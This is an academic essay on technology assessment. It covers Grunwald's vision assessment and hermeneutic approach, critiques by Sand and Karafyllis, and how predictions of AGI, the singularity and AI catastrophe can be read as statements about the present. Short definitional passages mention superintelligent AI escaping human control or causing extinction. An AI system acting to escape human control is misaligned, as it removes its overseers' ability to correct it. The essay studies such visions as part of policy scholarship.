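# Reading AGI Futures as Statements about the Present: Vision Assessment and Hermeneutic Technology Assessment

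## Technology assessment and its problem with distant futures

Technology assessment (TA) is research that advises parliaments, governments and the public on the possible consequences of technologies. It began as a service to politicians. The United States Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to give members early indications of the good and bad effects a technology would probably have. Congress closed the office in 1995, but by then the idea had spread to Europe. The German Bundestag decided in 1989 to create a similar office, and a network of European parliamentary TA bodies followed in 1990. Grunwald, Krings and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Roots*, tell this history in their introduction to a collection of early German texts and see risk, in the sense of probable harm, as central to TA.

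Armin Grunwald, the first of these editors, has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe since 1999 and the Bundestag's office since 2002. He trained as a physicist and took up philosophy as a counterweight to his technical work. *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), a long written interview, covers his view of the field. He distinguishes three settings for TA: advice to policymakers, public dialogue, and cooperation with engineers while they design. The Bundestag's office belongs to the first. The parliamentary groups have to agree on its topics and on approving its results, but the researchers work independently in between. They present several options, with arguments for and against each, and leave the choice to the elected members, an approach Grunwald likes to compare to drawing maps for someone else's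 journey.

### The classical model

In *Technikfolgenabschätzung als „Assessment“ von Debatten*, Grunwald repeats one of the classical descriptions of TA, as research on the consequences of technology, done to advise policymakers. Assessors estimate a technology's effects on areas such as health, jobs and the environment, judge those effects against criteria such as safety or sustainability, and pass the result to the people who must decide about research money, regulation or a public dispute. For example, if a manufacturer wants to use nanoparticles to make food keep longer, assessors can look into the hazards, compare labelling rules and consumer protection measures, and tell a ministry what each option would probably achieve.

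The demand for technology assessment comes largely from technologies that worked as intended but also caused harm. Asbestos insulated well, and chlorofluorocarbons worked well in refrigerators and spray cans, but the lung disease and the hole in the ozone layer appeared decades later. Grunwald takes this point from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that the hard ethical problems of modern technology come from machines that work smoothly.

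Grunwald (2015), in *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("the hermeneutic extension of technology assessment"), calls this model consequentialist. He means only that its guidance comes from knowledge of consequences, and is not referring to the ethical theory of the same name. He also notes that, oddly, the assessor studies consequences that do not exist yet and perhaps never will. The model therefore presupposes that someone can anticipate these consequences on the basis of reasons.

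At first, assessors tried to meet that precondition with forecasts. Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues (1998), in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, list forecasting, impact assessment and policy studies as the traditional core of the discipline. The forecasts had a poor record. Grunwald (2012), in *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* ("technology futures as a medium of debates about the future and of shaping technology"), gives the example of energy forecasts from the 1960s. The forecasters agreed fairly well because they all assumed that energy consumption grows at the same rate as the economy, and such an assumption is very hard to notice when everyone shares it. They were wrong because people used energy more efficiently after the oil crises of the 1970s, and consumption stopped growing in step with the economy.

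Technology assessment (TA) responded to this problem by replacing the single forecast with a set of scenarios, such as business as usual, a best case and a worst case. The adviser looks for a strategy that works tolerably well in all of them. This is still the classical model, applied to several futures instead of one, and most TA still works this way. But it requires a defensible way to decide which futures belong in the set, which is difficult even for energy scenarios. Those that Grunwald compared in 2012 differ by up to a factor of about five in how they divide the total supply among energy sources. Still, the people who debate them are discussing coal, gas, wind and sunlight, and they know roughly what each of these can do.

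### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is a separate difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the control dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still steer it cheaply, but they do not know what effects it will have. Once it is widely used, they know its effects, but so much money has been invested in it and so many habits have formed around it that changing course is expensive or impossible. TA became more exposed to this dilemma as the field developed, because assessors began to work at the stage when they know least about a technology. *Rationality and the use of language* (Grunwald 2000) recounts how they moved from studying technologies already in use to looking ahead, so that society could influence a technology early.

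In a 1994 essay that Grunwald and colleagues reprint, the German TA theorist Gotthard Bechmann described a related problem with warnings. If people heed a warning and the harm doesn't occur, nobody can tell whether it would have occurred otherwise, and if they ignore the warning and the harm does occur, the warning was useless. The problem is extreme for warnings of an AI catastrophe, because if people ignore them and the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

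Grunwald thinks the Collingridge dilemma is exaggerated. He told Frigo that technology assessment exists and does its job, so an argument that makes it impossible must be flawed, and he finds the flaw in the strict division into "too early" and "too late". Real cases lie in between, and the assessor should fit the method to the knowledge available. Nanoparticles in food call for concrete options, while early ideas about synthetic biology call for more modest work, such as clarifying terms, finding out what is new and identifying who has a stake. The more speculative the consequences are, the less they can guide a political decision.

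This is a fair reply to the claim that TA must always come too early or too late, but it mostly sidesteps that claim for the earliest stage. He concedes, as Grunwald and Frigo record, that one branch of the dilemma applies in full there, because reliable knowledge of consequences is missing and the consequentialist model usually fails. The work he proposes for that stage prepares for a later assessment and does not itself assess the technology. He also warns that careful deliberation takes time, so if innovation keeps getting faster, assessors could arrive too late every time. He does not predict this, but he says it would be the final victory of technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt.

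### Nanotechnology between paradise and apocalypse

Around 2000 the earliest stage became a practical problem, because politicians started to ask about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) when it hardly existed. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had described its most ambitious form in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost any object atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring material abundance and new medicine, but he also warned of "grey goo", replicators that escape control and consume the living world.

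In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the dark side of this picture to a wide public with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering dangerous in a new way, and asked researchers to abandon some lines of work.

American officials were meanwhile much more optimistic. A 1999 government publication, quoted in *Vision Assessment* (Frey, Dobroc and colleagues, 2022), promised unprecedented control over "the fundamental building blocks of all physical things". In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a report on "converging technologies", sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. It described merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to improve human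 performance, which the editors thought might bring world peace and universal prosperity within the century. Grunwald noticed that Drexler and the writers on converging technologies typically used the plain future tense, "it will be", although they had no methodical forecast to support it.

Ministries and members of parliament in Germany and Britain wanted guidance, but the usual instruments did not help. An environmental impact assessment needs data, and there were almost none. A classical risk assessment needs some idea of the products, and nobody knew what they would be. Forecasting was hopeless for the same reasons.

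Scenarios also failed. Writing a useful set requires reasons for leaving certain futures out. The futures under discussion ranged from universal abundance to the end of life, and nobody had reasons for narrowing the range that the others would accept. Grunwald concluded that even thinking in alternative futures was an illusion in this case, because the space of possibilities was too large and too vague to reduce sensibly to a few scenarios.

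Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work, for chemical reasons. His argument seems to give scenario writers the limit they need on which futures to consider. Grunwald accepts that Smalley found serious problems of feasibility, but insists that the finding is only as good as today's knowledge. One might answer that this is true of every finding, and that a strong chemical objection is surely some reason to set one future aside. But the course of the dispute supports Grunwald. Drexler rejected the objection, the two men were still arguing in print in 2003, and a parliamentary adviser had no neutral way to decide between them.

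The wild versions also had effects whether or not they were feasible. Frey and colleagues report that images such as the self-replicating nanorobot fed into scientific, economic and political debate without participants having to believe in them literally. The images were vague enough for each party to interpret in its own way, which gave everyone a common subject to argue about. Those arguments then influenced funding, investment and public acceptance. If that is right, an adviser who had only checked whether the robots were feasible would have missed much of their effect on the field.

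Self-replicating assemblers have not appeared, and nanotechnology now yields ordinary products whose environmental impact assessors can study with their standard procedures. Grunwald sees the earlier, exploratory phase as preparation for this one. Nanotechnology is only one case, however, and the fading of one pair of extreme expectations is weak evidence about whether another pair will fade.

### From guiding visions to hermeneutic technology assessment

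Some tools for studying such pictures of the future already existed. In the 1990s, German social scientists, including Meinolf Dierkes, studied *Leitbilder*, or guiding visions. These are shared images, such as the paperless office, that help engineers, managers and customers work toward the same goal before a product exists. Frey and colleagues name this research as one source that later TA projects drew on.

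The term "vision assessment" comes from a book of that name, dated 2000, that Grunwald edited with the Dutch political scientist John Grin. In this literature, a vision is a far-reaching picture of a future changed by technology, hopeful or catastrophic, that circulates in public debate. Vision assessment analyzes and evaluates what such pictures contain and assume, who spreads them and what effects they have. In the opening chapter, *Outline*, Decker (2000) asked how to assess visions critically and how to construct them. The reasoning was that if visions guide the development of technology, anyone who wants to influence that development must be able to work on the visions. The book's cases came from information technology, health care and air warfare, and one chapter dealt with the prospect of robots replacing human beings.

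In the interview with Frigo, Grunwald presents vision assessment as something TA developed when nanotechnology left it without data. But the institute's notice of the book, ITAS's *Volume 4 of the series "Wissenschaftsethik und Technikfolgenbeurteilung" published* (1999), is dated 9 December 1999, some months before Joy's essay. The method therefore already existed as an aid to steering technology in a democracy, and the nanotechnology debate gave it a second use, as a way to speak responsibly about a field whose consequences nobody could estimate. The two uses are in some tension, because someone who wants to build better visions has to take a side in the debate, whereas an interpreter can try to stand back from it.

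In 2012 Grunwald called for a "hermeneutics of technology futures". Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, first developed for scripture, law and literature. He objected that people base debates and decisions on pictures of the future they have barely examined, which leaves the debates "blind" and open to capture by interests. By 2015 he had defined the programme's role within TA. Where neither forecasts nor scenarios can guide anyone, TA should turn to interpretation and study what the debate reveals about the people having it now. He meant this hermeneutic TA to extend classical TA rather than replace it.

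His colleagues in Karlsruhe took vision assessment in a more empirical direction. A group at ITAS has worked on it since 2012, and the institute began a basic research project on it in 2014. Frey and colleagues concluded from their cases that reading the documents and testing their claims is necessary but does not show how a vision affects the people who use it. The researchers had to watch field trials of smart electricity grids, for example, to learn that participants with very different skills used the vision of the future grid as a common point of reference and could cooperate on an experiment that nobody was able to plan in advance.

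### Four ideas about artificial intelligence

Frey and colleagues also count artificial intelligence among the technologies that attract visions of this kind. Four ideas dominate the debate about AI's more distant future, and they overlap enough to cause confusion.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count and how to test for them. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it in the following decade.

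The idea of an intelligence explosion is older. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, proposed it in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

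The singularity is the predicted point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to foresee or control. John von Neumann seems to have used the word in a similar way in the 1950s, but its present meaning owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In 1993, Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would be technically possible within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote a bestseller about the idea, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and put the date at 2045.

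AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the general concept of existential risk in 2002 for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His list of possible causes included badly programmed superintelligence and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He developed the AI case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

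These ideas and the nanotechnology visions came from overlapping circles of people. Joy wrote that his worries began with a conversation with Kurzweil, and Kurzweil's singularity needs nanotechnology as well as AI. The approach that TA researchers developed for the assembler is therefore reasonable to try on AGI. It fits only partly, because there was almost no nanotechnology to examine in 2000, whereas AI systems are in daily use and people can measure what they do. By Grunwald's rule that the method should follow the available knowledge, much of AI belongs to ordinary consequentialist TA, and only the most distant futures under debate call for interpretation. People disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

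Grunwald also has expectations of his own. In the interview with Frigo, he says that AI has neither a will nor intentions and simply calculates, and that hopes of salvation through ever more technology will fail. He may be right, but believers in AGI dispute such claims about machines and the future, and a reader who accepts them will find it easy to treat a prediction as a symptom of the present. What do we learn by reading predictions of AGI, the singularity and AI catastrophe as documents of the present, and what do we miss if some of them are true?

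## The philosophical argument for reading futures as statements about the present

Grunwald's case for studying visions as documents of the present starts from Augustine of Hippo's question about where the past and the future are. In his *Confessions*, begun around 397, Augustine decided that they exist only in people's minds, and that it would be more accurate to speak of a present of past things, a present of present things and a present of future things. Grunwald adopts this view in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*. People remember, expect and plan, but they do all of it now, a condition he calls the "immanence of the present".

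He combines it with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A present future is an image of the future that someone holds today, while a future present is what will actually be the case later. If an engineer in 2026 describes the year 2045, her description is a present future, and the state of the world in 2045 is a future present. There will be only one 2045, but many conflicting descriptions of it already exist. Researchers cannot yet study 2045 itself, but they can collect these descriptions, date them and find out who wrote them and why.

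### The steps of the argument

Grunwald spread his argument over several texts. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Nobody can observe future events, and nobody can deduce them by logic from what has happened so far.
2. People therefore make every image of the future in the present, out of what they know, value, want and fear at the time.
3. Where people have well-tested knowledge of how something behaves, they can agree on what to expect. Where they lack it, they fill the gaps with values, interests and guesses, and because people differ in these, their images of the future differ too.
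4. If the images differ so much that nobody has good reasons for preferring some of them, they cannot tell a decision-maker what will happen.
5. The images still contain information about the people who made them, and they still affect what people do today. Researchers can study both.

He concludes that in such cases TA should study visions for what they reveal about the present and for what they do in it.

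Grunwald gives the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in western Germany as an example of a vision that had large effects without coming true. Its supporters hoped for a nearly endless supply of nuclear energy. The reactor cost about seven billion marks, but public support for nuclear power almost disappeared during construction, especially after the Chernobyl disaster, and the finished plant never produced any electricity. The vision led to subsidies, demonstrations and a larger anti-nuclear movement. Grunwald uses cases like this to argue against the proposal that TA should ignore speculative visions. He associates the proposal with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose related "if and then" critique is that ethicists begin with "if this became possible" and slip into treating it as something on its way.

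Grunwald also thinks that advisers should stop talking about "shaping the future", though he admits that he uses the phrase himself. He argues that a decision only changes the present, and a lot can happen before its consequences arrive. This objection is partly about wording, since anyone who plants an orchard knows he is acting now and not in the year of the first harvest. But Grunwald also objects to what he calls planning optimism, the assumption that things will mostly turn out as the planners intended.

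### Taking a future apart

If people assemble a future from ingredients, someone else can take it apart and inspect them. Grunwald lists six kinds of ingredient:

- established knowledge, which the relevant discipline accepts by its own criteria;
- estimates that current knowledge supports but does not prove, for example of population change or energy needs;
- assumed continuities, meaning that whatever the author is not studying will go on roughly as before;
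- ad hoc assumptions, which the author takes as given without support, for example that Germany will stick to its nuclear phase-out, or that no comet will cause a catastrophe on Earth;
- values and expectations about how people ought to live;
- utopian ideas and speculation, including ideas from science fiction.

He calls the list a rough gradation and does not turn it into a scoring method, but it is enough to compare two futures before anyone can check either against events. Two examples he mentions elsewhere in the essay, school planning and settlements on Mars, show how this could work.

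Suppose a ministry wants to know how many pupils the country will have in ten years. The forecaster can rely mainly on the register of births, because almost every pupil who will then be ten or older is alive today. She also has to estimate future births and migration, and assume that the school starting age stays the same and that no war breaks out.

A vision of a settlement on Mars draws on established knowledge about how to land machines there. The cost of transport in thirty years is an estimate, and the expectation that governments or investors will keep paying for decades is an assumption of continuity. The belief that people can stay healthy and raise children in Martian gravity is an ad hoc assumption, since nobody has tried. The belief that humanity ought to spread to other planets is a value.

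The ministry has good reason to rely on the pupil forecast rather than the settlement plan because the forecast is better argued. It can judge this now, before anyone can know whether either future will come true.

The comparison is less mechanical than the list makes it look. Energy forecasters in the 1960s treated the link between energy use and economic growth as an established regularity, but it was an assumed continuity. An analyst using Grunwald's list in 1965 would probably have made the same mistake. Counting ingredients does not help much either, because a future based almost entirely on solid knowledge can still turn out wrong because of one bad assumption.

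Grunwald also wants the analyst to ask who designed a given future, for what purpose, and with what ideas about technology and society. These questions are useful, but the answers cannot settle whether the future is plausible, because a company that profits from a forecast may still be right.

An analyst who judges one future better supported than another is saying something about what to expect, and so is not only describing the present. She can hardly avoid such judgements, because without them she could not tell a speculative vision from a sound forecast.

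### Three modes of orientation

According to Grunwald, how much a decision-maker can learn from a set of futures depends on how far those futures agree. He distinguishes three modes of orientation, or ways futures can guide a decision.

Mode 1 is orientation by forecast. The futures have to converge, and their agreement has to rest on an understanding of the causes or on reliable statistics. The adviser can then recommend the best decision for the expected conditions. For instance, if the forecasts of pupil numbers agree, the ministry can work out how many teachers to train.

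Grunwald is suspicious of this mode even as an ideal. It requires people to split the future into a part that is already fixed and a part that is open to choice, and they seldom explain where they draw the line. They then derive the fixed part from present knowledge, and the best decision from the fixed part. If both derivations worked perfectly, a computer could make the decision, and nothing would be left to debate or choose, even in the part that was supposed to be open. He regards this as a technocratic ideal. He also thinks forecasts fail most often where people need them most, and compares them to weather forecasts, which are reliable in stable weather, when people don't need them. The comparison is a little unfair, because meteorologists regularly forecast storms days ahead.

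Mode 2 uses a set of scenarios for orientation, as most present-day TA does. The futures may differ, but only within what Grunwald calls a corridor, a range the participants accept as plausible, with reasons for excluding anything outside it. His standard case is energy policy, where insulating houses would be a robust measure because it is probably worthwhile whether demand rises a lot or only a little. Grunwald sees this disagreement between scenarios as an advantage, because politicians who see several scenarios are reminded that they have a choice, and are led to ask where the country should be heading as well as where it is heading.

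Mode 3 is for cases without a corridor, where the only guidance comes from what the futures reveal about the present. One example is human enhancement, the use of technology to improve the bodies and minds of healthy people. Some expect it to even out inborn differences and make society fairer, while others expect it to intensify competition for influential positions and produce a class of superhumans. An adviser who cannot tell a parliament which of these will happen can still show what each side assumes about the technology, and point out that both are arguing about fairness and competition in the society they live in now.

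Grunwald says this kind of advice only improves the conditions for democratic debate. It supports "deliberative choice", which he contrasts with the "rational choice" of mode 1. He still thinks it is necessary, because when anything seems possible, every interest group can pick the future that justifies what it already wanted to do.

The scheme sorts futures by how much people agree about them, but people can agree and still be wrong, as the energy forecasters were. Disagreement can also mislead, because people with a stake in a dispute can keep it going long after the evidence has settled it, as tobacco companies did over lung cancer. Grunwald guards against mistaken agreement by requiring causal or statistical knowledge for mode 1. His scheme guards less well against prolonged disputes, which can make a field look like a case for mode 3 even when one side has much better evidence.

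He acknowledges that convergence and divergence lie on a continuum, and that deciding which mode fits a given set of futures requires a separate assessment. Someone therefore has to weigh the evidence about a future before reading that future as a document of the present. For AGI, this preliminary judgement is disputed.

### The example of tomorrow's weather

A forecast of tomorrow's weather is also an image of the future that people make today. Nobody has observed tomorrow, and the meteorologist works entirely with present measurements and theories, so the first two steps of Grunwald's argument apply fully to her. Yet we can learn something about tomorrow from her forecast, and it would be odd to study it mainly for her hopes and fears.

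The first two steps apply equally to an astronomer who calculates an eclipse and a fortune-teller who reads palms, so they don't explain why we should trust one and interpret the other. The third step does, because the astronomer has well-tested knowledge and the fortune-teller has none. Grunwald more or less grants this, since he accepts that astronomers can agree on knowledge about the future by following the rules of their science. His argument for interpretation therefore depends on the premise that we know too little about certain technologies, and only slightly on the fact that nobody can observe the future.

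Augustine also offers an argument against the stronger reading. In a passage that Grunwald quotes, he says that people do not see future events, but may see their causes and signs, which already exist, and predict from those. So the present contains evidence about the future, and we always have to ask how good that evidence is. Augustine thinks the past also exists only in present minds and records, but this doesn't lead anyone to conclude that history books are only about the historians who wrote them.

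The fourth step has a similar problem. Grunwald often supports it by saying that no sensible conclusion follows from contradictory or arbitrary premises. Contradictions between scenarios do no harm by themselves, because advisers treat the scenarios as alternatives and do not assert them all at once. The problem is arbitrariness, which also comes from a lack of knowledge.

Grunwald has two reasons for thinking that knowledge about society will often stay limited, and the weather example addresses neither. First, every image of a future society involves values, and people in a free society disagree about values. More data will not remove that disagreement, so he doubts that big data and faster computers will restore the earlier confidence in forecasting. Second, people react to what others say about the future, unlike the weather, so a forecast about society can bring about or prevent what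 it describes.

Grunwald's example of prevention is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which described a world without birdsong if farmers went on using pesticides such as DDT. Governments later banned DDT for most uses, and the silent spring did not come. He infers that such extrapolations convey no truth about the future and serve to draw attention to a problem in the present. The example suggests a different lesson. Carson's warning deserved attention because there was good evidence for her claim about what the pesticide does to birds. That claim was the most important thing in the book, and a researcher who studied it only for what it revealed about American anxieties in 1962 would have missed it. I. J. Good's condition that a superintelligent machine be docile has the same conditional form as Carson's warning.

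Thin knowledge can be temporary, unlike the immanence of the present, so the case for interpretation has to be made separately for each technology. That case weakens as evidence comes in, as happened with nanotechnology. Grunwald is not entirely consistent about how thin the evidence was even for nanotechnology. In *Shaping the present* he writes that natural science proved assemblers unfeasible, but elsewhere he treats Smalley's objection to them as provisional. If science did prove them unfeasible, people had grounds for removing at least one future from the debate, and the remaining futures were less arbitrary than he claims.

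On this argument, interpretation can cover only part of the work of TA, so Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) present hermeneutic TA as an extension of consequentialist TA, not a replacement for it. In the 2026 interview, Grunwald and Frigo record five kinds of knowledge that TA needs: hermeneutic knowledge, and knowledge of systems, possible consequences, norms and available measures. An assessor with only hermeneutic knowledge would therefore not be doing TA in Grunwald's sense.

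### Responsibility for meaning

In his later work Grunwald adds an ethical claim. He argues that people begin to debate a technology publicly when someone gives it meaning by connecting it with an image of a future society, and that a laboratory result alone does not start the debate. *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (Grunwald, 2017), which concerns new and emerging science and technology (NEST), mentions synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new functions. The biologist and entrepreneur Craig Venter presented the field as a way to solve the world's energy problem, while others discussed it as "playing God". People who hear Venter's account first will probably ask whether the fuel will be cheap enough, while people who first hear that scientists are playing God will ask whether they should be doing this at all.

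Giving a technology a meaning is an action. People do it for a purpose, such as raising money or sounding an alarm, and they choose means, such as books, diagrams or films. It has consequences, because it influences what others regard as an opportunity or a risk, and so which research gets funded and which meets resistance. Since people are responsible for their actions, Grunwald concludes that they are responsible for the meanings they give to technologies. He cites the ethicist D. S. Horner, who held forecasters accountable for their forecasts as people are for their promises.

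On this view, people are responsible for the effects of talking about a future, however unlikely that future is. Drexler and Joy are responsible for how their warnings affected the debate on nanotechnology even if self-replicating machines are impossible. Grunwald grants that they could not foresee or control what others would make of their words, but he thinks people can be responsible under uncertainty. He still reasons from consequences, but he has moved from those of the technology, which may be decades away, to those of talking about it, which begin at once. This weakens the Collingridge dilemma, though he wonders whether the dilemma has only moved elsewhere.

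Grunwald is right that speakers have a responsibility whatever the odds, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether they have met it without considering the odds. A doctor who tells a patient that he has a year to live is responsible for saying so, but whether she acted well depends largely on the test results she had. Likewise, a researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone is reckless if her evidence is poor, but if it is good, she would have been wrong to keep quiet. Grunwald himself asks whether it is sensible to discuss such meanings without any assumptions about plausibility, and leaves the question to further research.

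His claim also has an empirical premise, that the first meaning people give to a technology strongly influences the later debate. He describes the debate as a hermeneutic circle, a term he takes from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer for reaching a new understanding through repeated rounds of conversation. He argues that later speakers can change the first framing only gradually. His main example, nanotechnology, does not support this very well. By his own account, that debate moved from unchallenged optimism to dystopian fear and then became normal within a couple of decades. He calls for research on the "biographies" of such meanings, which would properly test the premise.

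The responsibility extends to TA researchers, who sometimes produce futures, such as energy scenarios, and sometimes use, criticize or merely observe those of others. A parliamentary office that publishes a report on human enhancement tells members that the subject deserves their time, even if the report is sceptical throughout.

### Whose futures get interpreted

Martin Sand, a philosopher in Delft, supports hermeneutic TA in *On "not having a future"* (Sand, 2019) and asks what interpreting the field's own record would reveal. He finds that the visions that received most of the attention came from a small group of highly educated, well-off men in the Northern Hemisphere.

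He illustrates this with an episode from a book by the historian Patrick McCray. In August 1977 the physicist Gerard O'Neill presented his plans for space colonies to about a thousand enthusiasts at a museum in Los Angeles. Outside, laid-off workers held signs, one of which read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". The workers also had a view of the future, but not the kind that TA institutes usually study.

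Sand distinguishes five things it could mean to say that such people do not have a future. They may have a short life expectancy, which he sets aside as irrelevant here. They may lack the education to judge where a science is going. They may have lost hope that anything they want will happen. They may have no grand technological vision of society. Or they may know what they want but have no way to make powerful people listen. These are different problems. A course on AI, for example, may help people who lack knowledge, but it does not help those whom powerful people ignore.

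He argues that people don't need a technological vision to have a future. Someone who wants a job, or wants to keep the trees in a park, has a view about what should come first. Up to 100,000 people joined the protests against Stuttgart 21, a project to rebuild the city's main railway station, and the conservative state government later lost power. The protesters did not need a rival theory of technological progress to have that effect.

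One can assemble the programme's reply from Grunwald's own texts. Grunwald argues that scientists and politicians should not be the only ones to give technologies their meaning, and that citizens and other groups should take part early. He thinks that perhaps the most important role of TA in new fields is the critical one of confronting a prominent vision with alternatives. In the conversation with Frigo he goes further and treats including affected people as constitutive of TA.

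Sand agrees with much of this but warns that participation has its own problems. Workshops that train people to imagine high-tech futures may impose on them a way of thinking they do not share. Some people would rather leave the future to experts, as savers leave their money to a bank, and he thinks they have a right to. Adding more visions also makes it harder to choose between them, so most of the new participants will see their own vision fail.

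Grunwald could also point out that the Bundestag has a say in which topics its TA office studies. That explains some of the bias but does not remove it, because members of parliament hear about the future from the same few prominent people as everyone else.

Sand's criticism raises a problem for mode 3 that participation cannot fully solve. Grunwald says that by interpreting futures we learn something about "ourselves" and our society. But if the futures come from a few authors and entrepreneurs, we learn mostly about those people and the public that finds them interesting. Sand gives Kurzweil as another example, and an interpreter who reads him needs additional evidence before saying anything about what society hopes or fears.

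### Karafyllis against vision assessment

Nicole Karafyllis, also a philosopher, had earlier attacked the method from outside. *Facts or Fiction?* (Karafyllis 2009) criticized the version of vision assessment that Grunwald and his Karlsruhe colleagues then described.

Her first objection is that there was hardly any public debate about nanotechnology to assess. Most people were not interested, and many scientists rejected the label. Ethicists wrote about nanotechnology anyway, and their writing made it seem more real.

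She also finds the method vague and its premises biased. It does not specify which media the assessor should analyze. It treats nanotechnology as a "future technology", although it will only be one if people want it and buy it. She thinks the method aims at a consensus on one future for the whole society, which experts and journalists would work out among themselves.

Her third argument is historical. In the 1990s, politicians came to see TA as too critical and as an obstacle to progress. In her account, researchers responded with the scenario approach, which was less critical, and vision assessment grew out of that approach.

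The fourth argument concerns responsibility. Researchers who write a scenario on a topic such as fresh water for future generations state their values at the start, so others can hold them to account, whereas researchers who assess visions select and combine the values of experts and journalists, and their own values influence the assessment without being visible. She traces all these problems to a basic mistake, the belief that one can assess whether a technology is desirable without sound knowledge of whether it is feasible.

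Karafyllis uses the South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius to show how far experts and the public can differ. Pistorius, who ran on carbon-fibre prostheses, wanted to compete in the 2008 Olympics. The athletics federation barred him after scientists found that the prostheses gave him a mechanical advantage, but a sports court overturned the ban because the evidence was insufficient. Many officials and scientists worried about the purity of sport, while the public, in her account, mostly saw a disabled man overcoming a limit. When a journalist asked Pistorius whether he saw himself as a cyborg, he answered that he hated science fiction. Someone who had studied only experts' visions would have learned little about how he or his supporters saw the matter.

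Grunwald's later texts contain answers to much of what Karafyllis says, though they are not a reply to her. In *Shaping the present* he wants TA to keep alternatives open and add new ones, even if this makes decisions slower and more complicated, so the charge that he wants one future for one society does not fit these texts. An interpreter can also ask why other people believe a technology has a future without sharing that belief. The method is no longer tied to nanotechnology, since the Bundestag's office has also considered what brain research, synthetic biology and human enhancement mean for society.

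Grunwald could now accept her remark that ethicists helped to make nanotechnology seem real, because it follows from his own claim about responsibility for meaning. He has also come close to her position on hidden values. He told Frigo that TA cannot avoid evaluation and should do it explicitly and transparently, so that others can trace and criticize the result. But this describes how assessors ought to work, and readers can only tell whether they do from their finished studies.

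The objection about feasibility is harder to answer. Grunwald can reply that interpretation does not settle whether a technology is desirable, and that consequentialist TA takes over as soon as there is enough knowledge. This reply works as long as the interpreter only clarifies the debate. If she also advises a parliament to take a vision more or less seriously, she needs a view on whether it could come true. Karafyllis is right that media analysis and interviews about hopes and fears will not provide one.

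## Case studies: how a vision is interpreted, worked on the singularity

In principle, vision assessment includes the question of feasibility that Karafyllis found missing. In papers on nanotechnology from the 2000s, Grunwald divided the method into three steps: analysis, evaluation and management. The evaluation includes a check on what is feasible. The steps overlap, and an assessor usually goes back and forth between them.

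In the analysis, the assessor collects the books, speeches, images and funding programmes through which a vision circulates. She separates what the authors claim to know from what they want, and looks for unstated premises. In the evaluation, she asks how well present knowledge supports each claim, how far the technology is from working, and whether the values can be defended. She can't judge this from the texts alone, so she has to consult chemists about nanotechnology or computer scientists about AI. In the management step, she decides what to do about the vision. She might bring a rival vision into the debate, organize a public discussion, or advise a ministry to commission an ordinary risk study of one part of it.

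In *The Futures Circle*, Mehnert (2024) quotes a set of questions for the assessor that Grunwald published in 2013. The assessor should find out which parts of a vision are factual and which are normative, whether they fit together rationally, and which norms stay hidden. She should also ask where the vision comes from, how people use it in public debate, how it differs from its rivals, and what we can learn from it about ourselves. Mehnert thinks these questions are good but too large and varied to tackle all at once.

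Twenty-three researchers, including Grunwald, had already tried to organize such questions after a 2016 workshop in Karlsruhe. In *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways of studying a vision. In the first, the assessor examines which present interests, norms and power relations the vision expresses. A plan for nursing robots, for example, may leave out the option of reorganizing nursing homes. In the second, the assessor examines how people use the vision in laboratories, ministries and newspapers. The researchers think both are needed to judge how much a vision matters, which fits what the Karlsruhe group learned from the smart-grid trials.

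An assessor's advice always affects the debate she is studying, and Frey and Schneider, in *Transformatives Vision Assessment*, want some assessors to do so deliberately. They propose that researchers help reshape visions to strengthen democracy and sustainable development, for instance by helping employees or patients develop their own visions of the future, which these groups seldom have the means to publicize. The researchers should disclose their values and interpretations while they do this. Disclosure is honest, but reshaping visions turns the management step into advocacy. A member of parliament who doesn't share the researchers' goals has less reason to trust their analysis of a company's vision, however careful it is.

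### The Futures Circle

Mehnert takes his structure from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who argued in *Time and Narrative* that understanding a story requires looking at more than its plot. An author starts from a world that she and her readers already understand, and arranges parts of it into a plot. The readers then bring the story into their own lives, where it may change how they see things. Ricoeur called these steps prefiguration, configuration and refiguration, and Mehnert makes each one a stage in the study of a vision.

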